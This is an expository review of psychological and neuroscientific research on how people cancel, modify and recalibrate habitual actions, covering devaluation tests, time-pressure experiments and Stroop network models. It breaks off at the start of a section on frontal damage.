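# Cognitive control over habits: how automatic actions are cancelled, modified and recalibrated

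## What are habits, and what does it mean to control them?

Cognitive control is the ability to act on a current goal when a habit, or some other automatic response, pushes towards something else. Psychologists and neuroscientists study it through reaction-time experiments, brain scans, observations of people with brain damage, and everyday mistakes. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, the cognitive psychologist Donald Norman (1981) describes one such mistake from his own commute. He leaves the university meaning to drive to the fish store. The route is almost the same as the route home, which he has driven far more often, and the two separate at only one point. If the plan to turn off is not active enough in his mind when he gets there, he misses the turning and drives home without the fish.

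Staying on the road home is a *habit*, a learned response that a situation triggers directly, whether or not the person still wants its outcome. Habits belong to a larger class of *automatic responses*, which start without the person intending them at that moment. Some automatic responses, such as turning towards a loud noise, don't have to be learned. Driving to the fish store would have been a *goal-directed action*, which a person chooses because they want its expected outcome now.

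The 2019 article *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* distinguishes habits from goal-directed actions by what the behaviour varies with. A man who drinks beer after work to get drunk would accept any other drink with the same effect, whereas habitual drinking varies more with the setting than with the result. *Hierarchical Action Control*, also from 2019, counts an action as goal-directed only if it changes both when it stops causing its outcome and when that outcome loses its value. An experimenter can reduce the outcome's value, a procedure called outcome devaluation. The same article cautions that proving that an action is a habit is not straightforward.

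Norman's error is a *slip of action*: the habitual response appears although the person knows that it is now wrong. He calls this kind of slip a capture error, because a more practised sequence takes over from a similar but less practised one. In *Conflicted between Goal-Directed and Habitual Control, an fMRI Investigation*, Watson, van Wingen and de Wit (2018) describe a distracted driver who has changed jobs and sets out for the new office but takes the road to the old one. In *Rule reactivation and capture errors in goal directed behaviour* (2018), somebody opens a browser to pay the bills and starts answering email. Norman went through roughly a thousand slips, about 200 of them from his own collection. Such collections show what forms slips take, but they don't reliably show how often habits prevail, since people can only report the slips they notice. People catch many slips as they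 happen, and Norman infers from this that whatever monitors an action must be separate from whatever selects and runs it.

The neuroscientist Jonathan Cohen (2017), in *The Wiley Handbook of Cognitive Control*, defines cognitive control as the capacity to keep acting towards a goal when some other behaviour is "more habitual or immediately compelling". He treats "executive function" as a synonym, and many researchers say "executive control". A person can know the goal and still fail to act on it. David Badre, in *Cognitive Control*, describes patients with damage to the front of the brain who could state the rules of a task while breaking them. One of them got ready for bed in somebody else's bedroom. Another, a former nurse, picked up a blood pressure apparatus and used it merely because she saw an outstretched arm. Badre describes control as whatever turns knowledge into action. This doesn't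 explain how control works, and Cohen concedes that the construct on its own reveals little about mechanisms.

### Automatic and controlled processing

Much of the modern vocabulary goes back to two linked papers that Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin published in 1977. Before each trial, their participants memorised one to four characters. They then saw twenty displays in rapid succession, each containing one to four characters, and reported whether any memorised character had appeared. Shiffrin and Schneider (1977), in *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, call the number of memorised characters multiplied by the number in each display the load. For example, the load is eight when a participant looks for four characters in displays of two, because there are eight possible comparisons per display.

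The experimenters also varied whether characters could switch between being targets and distractors. Under *consistent mapping*, a target was never a distractor. For example, the participant might always look for digits among consonants. Under *varied mapping*, targets and distractors came from the same pool, so a K could be a target on one trial and a distractor on the next.

With varied mapping, accuracy fell sharply as the load increased. With consistent mapping, the load made almost no difference, and every consistent condition was easier than the easiest varied one. Shiffrin and Schneider concluded that people used a different process in each condition. In the varied condition, they made comparisons one at a time, which is slow and takes effort but can be redirected at will (*controlled* processing). In the consistent condition, the targets had come to attract attention by themselves,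 whatever else was on the screen (*automatic* processing).

Reaction times support the same conclusion. Schneider, Dumais and Shiffrin (1982), in *Automatic/Control Processing and Attention*, report that in varied search each additional item added a roughly constant delay, which was twice as long when there was no target. We would expect this pattern if people check items one at a time and stop when they find the target, on average about halfway through. Practice alone did not remove the delay. In one experiment they review, it was 36.8 milliseconds per memorised item in the first five days and 36.0 in days 26 to 30.

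The original design used digits and consonants, categories that everybody learned at school, so the advantage of consistent mapping might have come from the categories rather than the consistency. Shiffrin and Schneider dealt with this by using only consonants, nine from the early part of the alphabet against nine from the late part. Four new participants began by detecting just over half of the targets and reached about 90% within 1,500 trials. The group was small, and it learned a habit of attention, which is quite different from a habit of driving. Still, a commute has the same consistent mapping as the experiment, because the driver has made the same turn at the same junction hundreds of times.

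### Routine and supervision

Search experiments do not explain how one routine displaces another at a junction, a problem Norman took up with the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice. In their model, presented in *Attention to Action* (1980), memory structures called schemas control pieces of learned behaviour. A schema for driving home activates lower ones for steering, braking and changing gear. Each schema has an activation value, which rises when a higher schema activates it and when the situation matches its trigger conditions, and falls when a competing schema inhibits it. Once the value passes a threshold, the schema controls behaviour. Norman and Shallice call this competition *contention scheduling*, and it is enough for routine activity.

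They put a *supervisory attentional system* on top of it, which can raise the activation of some schemas and lower that of others. People need this system to plan, make decisions, correct something that has gone wrong midway, handle new or dangerous tasks, overcome strong habits and resist temptation. The system biases the competition between schemas but never selects an action directly, so a habit can still take over if the situation triggers it strongly enough, even while the person is deliberately attending to something else. Norman and Shallice use this to explain why a printed colour word intrudes when people try to name the colour of its ink (the Stroop task).

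Years of practice and a familiar junction strongly activate the home route. The fish store route depends on a supervisory boost, which fades if the driver becomes absorbed in the radio, and the driver then misses the turning. Similarly, one of the two men had decided against another bite of a rich dessert, but his attention lapsed briefly and "the cake got eaten".

The model also explains why patients with frontal damage may stick to a rule long after it has stopped working and yet be easily distracted. Both symptoms follow from a loss of supervision. Without it, a schema that is much stronger than the others keeps control, while several schemas of similar strength continually displace one another. The model has good explanatory reach but less support from rigorous tests, and Norman and Shallice were open about the limits of their evidence. Many of the available experiments concerned attention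 in perception and did not test their ideas directly, and the model fitted best with people's reports of their own experience of acting.

The idea of control is also open to an old objection, that it assumes a *homunculus*, a little man inside the head who does the controlling and whose own behaviour then needs explaining. *Banishing the Control Homunculi in Studies of Action Control and Behavior Change* (Verbruggen, McLaren and Chambers, 2014) argues that psychology has never got rid of this assumption, and that dividing the single controller into functions such as "shifting", "updating" and "inhibition" mostly replaced one homunculus with several. If a driver goes to the fish store instead of following her usual route, saying that she inhibited her habit restates what happened without explaining how she did it. Nor can a psychologist tell what went wrong from a low score on a test of "inhibition".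 A driver who brakes too late for a pedestrian may have trouble stopping a movement, or may have been slow to see the pedestrian. Verbruggen and colleagues prefer to break performance down into detecting a signal, selecting an action and executing it, and then ask what adjusts each step.

By that standard, contention scheduling does fairly well, since one can build activation, mutual inhibition and a threshold into a working model. The supervisory system does worse, because Norman and Shallice list the situations that require it but say much less about how it detects them. The term "inhibition" is also ambiguous. According to Cohen, many researchers assume that frontal cortex suppresses habits directly, but this has little direct support outside the study of reflexes. Control might instead strengthen the wanted response, which then suppresses its competitors.

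### Cancelling, modifying and recalibrating

"Controlling a habit" can mean quite different things, and it helps to keep three operations apart.

To *cancel* is to stop an action that a person is preparing or has already begun. For example, the driver starts to follow the road home, notices, and stops turning the wheel. In Norman and Shallice's model, a change of bias is not enough to do this, because once a schema has been selected, it runs until it reaches its goal, even if its activation drops, unless something blocks it or actively switches it off. Cancelling only ends the wrong action, so the driver still has to set off for the fish store.

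To *modify* a habitual action is to replace it with another response on one occasion. The driver keeps the plan to buy fish in mind while approaching the junction, and turns towards the store before the habitual response starts. The habit may be just as strong the next evening. In the model, a schema's activation returns to its normal value as soon as attention to it ends.

To *recalibrate* is to change the habit, or how control is applied to it, so that the person acts differently in future. The driver might shop for fish every evening until she takes the new turn automatically. Or she might go home without the fish once and pay more attention at that junction afterwards.

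Changing the habit itself can be very slow, as Shiffrin and Schneider found when they extended their consonant experiment. After 2,100 trials, they swapped the targets and distractors. They told the participants about the swap, but the participants' trained attention kept responding to the old targets, and their performance dropped well below where they had started as beginners. They had originally needed about 900 trials to detect 90% of the targets, and after the swap they needed about 2,100.

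### Degrees of automaticity, and the use of habits

Most researchers now place automatic and controlled processing on a continuum, though the early papers treated them as two separate kinds. Cohen cites a 1988 experiment in which MacLeod and Dunbar taught people to call arbitrary shapes by the names of colours. When a shape appeared in a colour that conflicted with its new name, the colour interfered and people were slow to name the shape. They named the colour quickly, without interference from the shape. Yet colour naming is the textbook example of a controlled process when it competes with reading a printed word. How automatic a response looks therefore depends on both how much a person has practised it and the response it competes with.

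A single action can also be partly controlled and partly automatic. Schneider and colleagues thought it hard to find any task that people perform without both kinds of processing. *On Automaticity and Control* defines a process as controlled with respect to a feature if it has that feature because the agent intended it to, and as automatic with respect to that feature otherwise. Norman meant to drive, so his trip was controlled as a drive, but it was automatic as a drive to his house.

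Habits are useful because they take little effort and leave people free to deal with harder problems at the same time, as *Development and Validation of a Daily Habit Scale* (2022) points out. Norman can talk to a passenger while driving home because he steers and brakes automatically. Schneider and colleagues estimate that an expert reader takes in 25 letters a second and still has capacity left for the meaning. Habits also group small acts together. In an example from the 2021 editorial *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, a regular tea drinker chooses to make tea, and the teabag, the hot water and the pouring follow as one unit. Norman and Shallice note that deliberate control can even harm the performance of a practised skill by making it slower and less smooth.

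Habits often serve a person's goals. On most evenings, the driver does want to go home. Experimenters set habits against goals because the evidence for a habit is most convincing when it produces something the person does not want, but the editorial warns against concluding that the two are natural opponents. They conflict because a cue triggers the behaviour without any check on whether the result is still worth having, which is also why habits take little effort.

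### The brain regions involved

Seven brain regions recur in research on habits and their control. Some of the evidence below comes from Watson and colleagues, who scanned 23 people as they pressed keys to collect pictures of fruit, some of which had lost their value. These scans show which regions are more active during a response, but not that a region causes it.

- The *prefrontal cortex*, the front part of the frontal lobes, represents the goals and rules that guide processing elsewhere in the brain.
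- The *orbitofrontal cortex* is its lower surface, and the outer part of it was more active in the scanner when a learned key press would have earned a fruit that had lost its value.
- The *anterior cingulate cortex*, on the inner face of each hemisphere, was also more active on those trials, where the habit and the goal called for different responses.
- The *premotor cortex*, which helps to prepare movements, was more active when people slipped and pressed the key anyway.
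- The *caudate* is part of the striatum, the input structure of the basal ganglia deep in the brain, and it was more active when people responded for fruit that still had value than when they slipped.
- The *putamen* is the caudate's neighbour in the striatum, and earlier studies that Watson and colleagues cite connect its rear part with habits.
- The *subthalamic nucleus*, a small structure in the basal ganglia, appears to belong to a general brake on action.

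## How can an experiment show that a habit has been overridden?

A correct response is poor evidence of control on its own, because the person may have had no habit to override. A driver who turns off for the fish store may have overridden a habit of driving home, or she may have moved house last week and not yet formed that habit. The turn would look the same in both cases. An experimenter therefore also needs evidence that the habitual response was ready to go when the person did something else.

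Errors are easier to interpret than correct actions, because they show which habit took over. Most laboratory tests are therefore designed to provoke slips of action. The drawback is that people who control their habits well rarely slip, so these tests provide very little evidence that they have habits.

### Devaluing the outcome

The classic test is outcome devaluation, which goes back to Adams and Dickinson's experiments with rats. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with illness. Finally, the rat returns to the lever, but pressing no longer delivers anything. If food still arrived, the rat might stop because it discovered during the test that pressing earned something it disliked. Without food, it can rely only on its memory of what the lever used to produce and its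 current attitude to that food. A rat that uses both will press less, while a rat that presses out of habit will keep pressing.

A rat might also press the lever less because it is full. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (2017) therefore compared a meal of the food the rat had worked for with a meal of a different food. Both meals fill the rat up, but only the first devalues the outcome of pressing.

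Savalia, Shukla and Bapi (2016) summarise the main result in *A Unified Theoretical Framework for Cognitive Sequencing*. Moderately trained rats adapt with little or no difficulty when the outcome loses its value, but overtrained rats, which kept practising long after learning the response, respond as before. The comparison matters because a rat can ignore devaluation for reasons unrelated to habit, such as never having learned which food the lever produced. If the rats with more practice are less sensitive to devaluation and nothing else differs, practice is the likely cause.

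The number of repetitions isn't the only influence, though. In the lever experiment, the lever slid into the cage at the start of each trial. The 13 rats were sensitive to devaluation after one session but quickly became insensitive over the next few. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, suggests that an animal pays less attention to what it is doing once cues predict the reward well, and that the action then becomes a habit. In the experiments he reviews, uncertainty about the reward prevented habits from forming.

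In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues used the satiety method with people and found that, after extended training, participants kept responding for food they no longer wanted. In their 2016 summary, Savalia and colleagues described overtrained humans and rats in the same sentence.

### The overtraining dispute

De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five later experiments that failed to induce habits in people by overtraining them. Other laboratories have also failed to find that extra training makes people less sensitive to devaluation. A second standard test, contingency degradation, changes the rules so that responding prevents the reward from arriving. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, also failed to detect habit induction with this test.

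A devaluation score depends both on how strongly the stimulus triggers the old response and on how well the person acts on the new goal. Practice could therefore strengthen a habit a great deal without changing the score, provided that participants could still suppress the habit. An unchanged score doesn't show that people failed to form a habit in a few days of pressing keys. Volunteers in a laboratory are well placed to suppress one, since they have just heard the new instructions and have little else to think about. Oh and Collins (2025), in *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, point out that scores on existing tasks tend to correlate with measures of goal-directed control and not with people's reports of their everyday habits, as we would expect if the tasks mostly measured control.

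Devaluation tests can also make the opposite error and detect habits that aren't there. *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) argues that when an experimenter fails to devalue the outcome properly, goal-directed actions look like habits. A person may keep pressing the crisps button because they still want the crisps, or because they have forgotten which button produces which snack. The test therefore needs a separate check that participants know what each response produces and no longer want the devalued outcome.

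### Forcing an early response

Hardwick and colleagues (2019), in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, propose that a stimulus triggers the preparation of a habitual response but not the movement itself, so a goal-directed response can replace it before the person starts to move. Someone could therefore prepare the habitual response on every trial without ever making a visible slip.

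To test this, experimenters taught 22 people which of four keys went with each of four letters of the Phoenician alphabet. After the participants had practised for 4,000 trials over four days, the experimenters swapped the keys for two of the letters. Without time pressure, people learned the new arrangement in about 40 trials. They needed about as many when they had barely practised the original arrangement, so by this measure four days of practice had not produced a habit.

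The experimenters then controlled how long participants had to prepare each response. Participants heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key on the fourth. A letter appeared at some point in the 1.2 seconds before that tone. With less than about 300 milliseconds to prepare, they could only guess. With roughly 300 to 600 milliseconds, they often pressed the old key for a swapped letter, and with longer, they mostly pressed the new one. In the first 300 milliseconds after accurate responding became possible, habitual errors were 25 percentage points more common after four days of practice than after minimal practice.

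Hardwick and colleagues explain this pattern with a simple model. The habitual response becomes ready at time *T*<sub>A</sub> after the letter appears, and the correct response at time *T*<sub>B</sub>, which is later on average. Both times vary independently from trial to trial. Once the correct response is ready, it replaces the habitual one. Leaving guesses and lapses aside, the probability that a person who has to respond at time *t* makes a habitual error is:

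P(habitual error at *t*) = P(*T*<sub>A</sub> < *t*) × P(*T*<sub>B</sub> > *t*)

In an invented example, the habitual response is ready by 450 milliseconds on 90% of trials and the correct one on 40%, so the chance of a habitual error is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. By 900 milliseconds the habitual response is always ready, but the correct one is ready on 95% of trials, so habitual errors fall to 5% even though the habit is just as strong. This model fitted the data of 17 of the 22 participants better than a model without habitual preparation did, but after minimal practice it did so for only one participant.

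In a second experiment, 14 new participants practised for 20 days, or 20,000 trials, and made even more habitual errors when they had to respond early. Hardwick and colleagues suggest that practice had made the old response ready sooner, rather than making the habit stronger. Because the correct response still took about as long to prepare, there was more time in which to make the error. When they put the faster preparation into the model and changed nothing else, it closely predicted the increase in errors.

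This is good evidence that people prepare habitual responses and then replace them. But it comes from comparing many trials at different delays, so it can't establish that a person overrode a habit on any particular trial. Someone who pressed the correct key at 900 milliseconds might have prepared no other response. Swapping the keys also doesn't test whether people keep working for something they no longer want, which is central to devaluation. Participants wanted to be correct throughout and only had to change how they earned a point.

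Luque and colleagues (2020) tested whether overriding a habit slows people down even when they respond correctly. According to Oh and Collins, each stimulus offered a choice of two responses, which earned outcomes worth 5, 10 or 100 points. Later, one type of outcome became worthless, so people sometimes had to avoid the response that had previously earned more points. They had 500 milliseconds to answer. Longer training did not make them choose the worthless outcome more often, but it did make them slower when they successfully avoided it, compared with their speed before the change. According to *The evaluation of devaluation*, this extra time, known as a *switch cost*, grew with training but was detectable only under time pressure.

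A switch cost addresses the original problem more directly, because it can distinguish between two drivers who both turn off for the fish store. If one hesitates at the junction more than she does on other days, she probably had to override a habit. But people also slow down when they are being careful or trying to remember a new rule. And if switch costs and habitual errors measured the same thing, people with larger switch costs should also make more habitual errors. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Martínez-López and colleagues that measured both in the same participants and found no correlation.

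### Time pressure or a different test?

Hardwick and colleagues had made two changes from de Wit and colleagues' approach: they limited people's time, and they asked people to choose a different response rather than withhold one. Rafei and colleagues set out to separate the effects of these two changes. They gave two groups the same training, with 1,440 trials over six days. Participants saw coloured buildings and chose between a telephone and a bicycle. The correct choice earned points and a picture of either a face or a landscape.

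On the seventh day, both groups had to respond in time with a tone, with 0.2 to 1.4 seconds to prepare. For one group of 28 people, two of the buildings now required the opposite choice. Their habitual errors fell by 19 percentage points between the shortest preparation times and the next shortest, and by 28 points at the longest, much as Hardwick and colleagues would predict. The other 29 people learned that one kind of picture had become worthless and that they should not respond to the buildings that led to it. They responded to those buildings slightly more often when they had more time.

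Much of that rise came from two participants who consistently did the opposite of what they were instructed to do. Rafei and colleagues then adjusted for how readily people responded overall by comparing responses to devalued buildings with responses to buildings that still had value. After this adjustment, habitual responding fell with time, but much less than in the other group.

A likely reason is that doing nothing is easy when time is short. At the shortest delays, people withheld about 83% of their responses to devalued buildings, but also more than a fifth of their responses to buildings that still had value. Someone too rushed to respond gets the devalued trials right by accident. Hardwick and colleagues had already suggested that the experiments by de Wit and colleagues might have missed habits for a related reason, since a person can prepare the old response without starting it.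 Rafei and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Du and Haith, who found that more practice made responses harder to withhold only for associations people had learned outside the laboratory, such as A with 1 and B with 2.

Memory was also a problem. Participants identified the picture that went with each building 93% of the time on the first day but only 79% on the last, and those who knew less tended to look more habitual. The experimenters retaught the pairs before the test, but participants may not have remembered them. A person who has forgotten the outcome can fail a devaluation test while trying to act on the goal, although people may well forget outcomes as they form habits.

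The experiment had no minimally trained counterpart for either group, so we can't be confident that long practice caused the early errors. It also allowed only two responses, so a random error looked the same as a habitual one.

### Letting people correct themselves

Oh and Collins avoided this last problem by using more keys. They also wanted to reveal habits without a strict deadline, by making people less inclined to hold back their first impulse.

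Participants moved a stick figure through a cross-shaped maze. One key brought the figure to the centre, a second sent it to one of four arms at random, and a third collected a star from that arm. Each of the six positions had its own key, and participants learned the keys by trial and error. One group practised for 200 trials and the other for 600. Both groups then practised for between 40 and 100 trials with a second figure of a different colour. For this figure, the keys for two of the arms were swapped, while those for the other two stayed the same.

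The final test mixed the two figures in random order. Each figure turned black after the first step, so people had to remember which one they were controlling. When the figure reached an arm, they had three seconds to press as many keys as they liked, without feedback, so they could try another key if the first was wrong.

At a swapped arm, a participant could press the correct key, the key that was correct for the other figure, or one of the keys that belonged to the remaining two arms. Oh and Collins call the second of these a slip error and the last a random error. Their *Habit Index* (HI) combines the proportions of both:

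HI = [P(slip, new) − P(random, new) ÷ 2] − [P(slip, old) − P(random, old) ÷ 2]

"Old" refers to trials with the first figure, whose keys people had practised for longer, and "new" to trials with the second. The formula halves the random errors because two keys count as random errors and only one as a slip, so a person pressing arm keys blindly would make half as many slips as random errors. The second bracket corrects for confusion between the figures, because someone who simply mixes them up will make slips in both directions and score about zero. A positive score means the person leans towards the mapping they have practised more.

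The following numbers are invented to show how the index behaves:

| Invented participant | Slips, new | Random errors, new | Slips, old | Random errors, old | Habit Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, 200 trials | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Ben, 600 trials | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Cem, 600 trials | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

For Ben, the calculation is (0.30 − 0.06) − (0.14 − 0.05) = 0.24 − 0.09 = 0.15. He presses the old key for the new figure more often than Ana does. Cem slips with the new figure exactly as often as Ana, but he gets the same score as Ben because he has become better at the old mapping.

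In the version of the experiment that Oh and Collins report most fully, 44 people practised for 200 trials and 48 for 600. The groups were about equally accurate overall, so the longer practice hadn't left people tired or confused about the new mapping. Among responses between half a second and one second after the figure reached the arm, the index was 0.154 higher in the 600-trial group (*p* = .040). In the last half second, the groups no longer differed reliably. When the 600-trial group made an error with the new figure, the first wrong press tended to come sooner than the first correct press on other trials.

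Seeing a participant press the old key, notice, and press the new one within the same three seconds is about as close as these experiments come to observing someone override a habit. Some of the evidence is weaker than one would like, though. The index fell more steeply over time in the 600-trial group than in the 200-trial group, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = .072). Cem's case is also a concern. Neither half of the index differed reliably between the groups on its own. The increase in slips with the new figure was the more dependable half in only one of the four versions of the task that had a reliable overall effect.

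Oh and Collins ran seven versions of their experiment, partly to find out which features mattered. When participants could press only one key at the arm, the effect of training was no longer reliable, which fits the idea that people hold back their impulses when they can't correct a mistake. The effect survived when the first two steps of the maze were removed, although this should have made the habit harder to detect. When the test included only the new figure, slips towards the old mapping became, if anything, more pronounced. Oh and Collins had expected this version to make it easier to stay in control, but participants seemed to relax. Modelling in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026) suggested that at least half of the participants adjusted the influence of a practised sequence according to whether it helped or hindered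 their goal. People vary how much control they apply, so an experimenter who changes a task may unintentionally change the amount of control too.

Oh and Collins also had to exclude about half of the participants in the original version, many of whom had failed to learn the new mapping or had repeatedly pressed several keys to collect points. A penalty for wrong answers reduced exclusions to about 30% but also weakened the effect of training. When another version tested the same people after 200 trials and again after 600, there was no reliable difference. Nobody has yet checked whether people with a high Habit Index have stronger habits in daily life.

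### A sudden change in mice

Most of these experiments compare a little practice with a lot, so they don't show what happens in between. In a standard satiety test, the experimenter has to interrupt training to feed the animal, and usually does so only once early in learning and once late. A habit that appeared overnight would therefore look the same as one that built up over weeks. In 2026, Sharlen Moore, Kishore Kuchibhotla and colleagues published a study in *Nature Communications* that followed mice continuously, using a method explained in Johns Hopkins University's *Habits form far faster than science previously thought, new research shows*.

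Moore and colleagues got around this by keeping the mice only mildly interested in the reward. The mice could always drink slightly acidic water in their home cages, so they were never very thirsty. They could earn plain water, which they preferred, by responding to a sound. At first, they responded only when they wanted the water. Then they switched, from one trial to the next, to responding every time, whether they wanted it or not. Some mice later went back to responding only when they wanted the water, even after a long period of habitual behaviour.

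The sudden change is hard to reconcile with the usual view that a habit grows slightly stronger with each repetition. It fits better with a result from Hardwick and colleagues, whose participants kept getting faster with practice while their habits looked all-or-nothing, although the data could not rule out habits of intermediate strength. Kuchibhotla infers from the suddenness that something in the brain must be controlling the switch, and recordings from the mice pointed to a candidate region. But a gradual build-up can also produce an abrupt change in behaviour without a separate controller if there is a threshold like the one in Norman and Shallice's model.

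The test also depends on knowing when a mouse wants water. If plain water became more attractive for some other reason, a mouse that responded every time would still be pursuing a goal. Bouton reports that a change of surroundings or an unexpected reward can restore goal-directed behaviour, so habits need not be permanent. But the mice that went back to ignoring the sound may have lost the habit, or they may still have prepared the response each time and held it back, and their behaviour at the spout would look the same in both cases.

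## How can a weaker response beat a stronger habit?

Hardwick and colleagues assume in their model that the correct response replaces the habitual one as soon as it is ready, but the model doesn't explain why the slower, less practised response should win.

Most explanations start from the Stroop task, which John Ridley Stroop introduced in 1935. Participants see colour words in coloured ink and either read the word or name the ink colour. The word and the ink colour match in a *congruent* stimulus and conflict in an *incongruent* one, such as GREEN in red ink. Experimenters compare both with neutral stimuli, such as a row of Xs in red ink.

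### Why words disturb colours

Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990), in *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, give typical times from earlier experiments. People take about 350 to 450 milliseconds to read a colour word and 550 to 650 to name the colour of a patch or a row of Xs. A conflicting word usually slows colour naming by about 100 milliseconds, and a matching word speeds it up by 20 to 50. Ink colour has virtually no effect on reading. Stroop's original effect was larger. According to *Information Theory and Cognition*, conflicting words increased his participants' response times by 74%, whereas 100 milliseconds is about 17% of a typical colour-naming time.

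Glaser and Glaser found in 1982 that a patch of colour did not interfere with reading a word, even when the colour appeared up to 400 milliseconds earlier, about twice the usual difference in speed between reading and naming colours. This counts against the simplest explanation of why words interfere with naming colours, which is that people read faster than they name colours, so the word affects the response first. If that were right, showing the colour early should have reversed the effect.

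Practice can strengthen a weaker response until it interferes with an established habit. MacLeod and Dunbar kept training the people who had learned colour names for shapes. At first, the colours interfered with shape naming, but the shapes didn't interfere with colour naming. After five days, each interfered with the other. After 20 days and 2,520 trials per shape, the shapes strongly interfered with colour naming, while the colours had much less effect on shape naming than before.

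### A network with two pathways

Cohen and colleagues built a small neural network to show how practice could produce this pattern. Each unit adds up its inputs and passes on an activation between 0 and 1. One pathway runs from the ink colours, through a layer of intermediate units, to the responses "red" and "green". The other runs from the words to the same responses. Cohen and colleagues trained the network on words ten times as often as on colours, so the connections in the word pathway became stronger. They never presented a word and a colour together during training, so the network could not have learned a special way of dealing with conflict.

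Two more units represent the tasks, one for naming colours and one for reading words. When either unit is active, it sends the same amount of activity to every intermediate unit in its pathway. This activity, called the *task signal*, represents the current goal and strengthens the pathway for that task. The signal is the same whether the ink is red or green, so it can't produce the answer by itself.

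The signal works because of the way each unit converts its total input, *x*, into activation:

f(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>)

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that is steep around zero and nearly flat at both ends. The intermediate units have a resting bias of about −4, which puts them on the flat lower part of the curve, where an input changes their output little. The task signal cancels this bias and moves the units to the steep part, where the same input changes their output much more.

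Evidence for each response then builds up in the network at a rate that depends on how far that response is ahead of its rival. The network responds when the evidence for one response reaches a threshold. A response with a narrow lead takes longer to reach it, which is why a conflicting word can slow people down without causing an error.

In simulations, the network was faster at reading than at colour naming, and only colour naming suffered from conflict. It also reproduced the finding that conflicting words slow colour naming more than matching words speed it up, which other researchers had attributed to two separate mechanisms. In the network, this happens because when the correct response is already on the upper part of the curve, more support adds little activation, but the same amount of opposition removes more.

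### A worked example

The following toy version has one unit for the word and one for the colour, and leaves out noise, timing and the later connections to the responses. The numbers are invented, but the word's input is 5 and the colour's is 2.5 because reading is the more practised skill. Both units have a resting bias of −4, and the task signal adds 4 to one of them.

| Task signal | Word unit | Colour unit | Which is ahead? |
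|---|---|---|---|
| None | f(5 − 4) = 0.73 | f(2.5 − 4) = 0.18 | Word, by 0.55 |
| On colour | f(5 − 4) = 0.73 | f(2.5 − 4 + 4) = 0.92 | Colour, by 0.19 |
| On word | f(5 − 4 + 4) = 0.99 | f(2.5 − 4) = 0.18 | Word, by 0.81 |

Without a task signal, the word wins easily, as a habit would. With the signal on colour, the colour wins narrowly because its pathway receives enough extra support to overtake the word. The word unit is exactly as active as before, so the habit has not been suppressed. With the signal on the word, the word wins by more than four times that margin and the colour hardly matters, as in the Stroop asymmetry.

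The colour unit overtakes the word unit only if the signal is greater than 2.5. With a signal of 2, the colour unit reaches 0.62 and the word unit still wins. Similarly, a driver may have the fish store in mind on her way to the junction, but too faintly to make her turn.

How strong a signal a response needs also depends on its competitor. If we replace the word with a barely practised shape that provides an input of 1, the shape unit reaches only 0.05, and the colour is ahead without any signal. In the full network, too, colour naming needed a stronger task signal against words than against newly learned shapes. Even reading slowed when its signal was reduced. Cohen and colleagues concluded that attention affects every process to some degree, and that practice makes a process less dependent on attention.

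When people had practised colour naming and shape naming about equally, they showed substantial interference in both directions, but the model showed little. The model was also much too slow at naming shapes early in training, until Cohen and colleagues added a slower, indirect pathway to represent the deliberate strategies that beginners use.

Prabhakaran, Grasemann and colleagues (2025), in *How the Stroop Effect Arises from Optimal Response Times*, object that models of this kind produce the effect by adjusting the strengths of pathways, without explaining why interference arises. In their model, a map of colour meanings activates a map of word forms, and units in each map excite their close neighbours and inhibit the rest. A printed word gives the second map a head start, which helps when the word matches the colour but interferes when it conflicts. The model took about 55 more steps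 to name a colour with a conflicting word than with a matching one. Prabhakaran and colleagues consider this delay a consequence of responding quickly overall. However, they set the strength of the word's effect on the map by balancing speed against errors, and the model still got 17% of the conflicting stimuli wrong. They also simulated only colour naming, so the results don't explain why colours hardly disturb reading.

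### The prefrontal cortex as a source of the task signal

The 1990 model includes a task signal but doesn't explain where it comes from. In *An Integrative Theory of Prefrontal Cortex Function*, Miller and Cohen (2001) propose that it comes from the prefrontal cortex. In their theory, prefrontal neurons stay active for as long as a goal matters, and this activity represents the goal and the means of achieving it. The activity also biases the competition between pathways elsewhere in the brain. Miller and Cohen took the idea of biased competition from Desimone and Duncan's account of visual attention, in which neurons that respond to different parts of a scene inhibit one another and a top-down signal helps some of them win.

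Miller and Cohen give the example of a pedestrian who is used to looking left before crossing the road and is now visiting England, where she should look right. Cues around her activate a prefrontal representation of being in England, which strengthens the pathway for looking right. She may cross several streets safely while this representation remains active. If it fades, she is likely to look left again. If she stays long enough, repeated use strengthens the pathway itself, and she can look right without keeping England in mind.

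The pathway from seeing the street to turning her head doesn't pass through the prefrontal cortex. Miller and Cohen compare the prefrontal cortex to a railway switch operator, who sets the tracks but doesn't carry the passengers. This would explain why people with frontal damage can often perform each part of a task but not organise the parts. One patient, for example, stirred his coffee and then added the cream.

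The brain must also select the right goal at the right time, and a theory that leaves this unexplained still relies on a homunculus. Miller and Cohen suggest that dopamine helps with this selection. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire in bursts when something, such as a banknote on the pavement, unexpectedly predicts a reward. A burst might briefly allow the prefrontal cortex to take up a new goal (picking up the money) and strengthen the connections that led to the burst. The brain could then learn when to change goals without another controller deciding for it. Simulations have shown that such a mechanism is plausible, but Miller and Cohen left open whether it could change a smaller goal, such as the next move in a game of chess, while preserving the larger strategy.

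### Frontal damage and the antisaccade task

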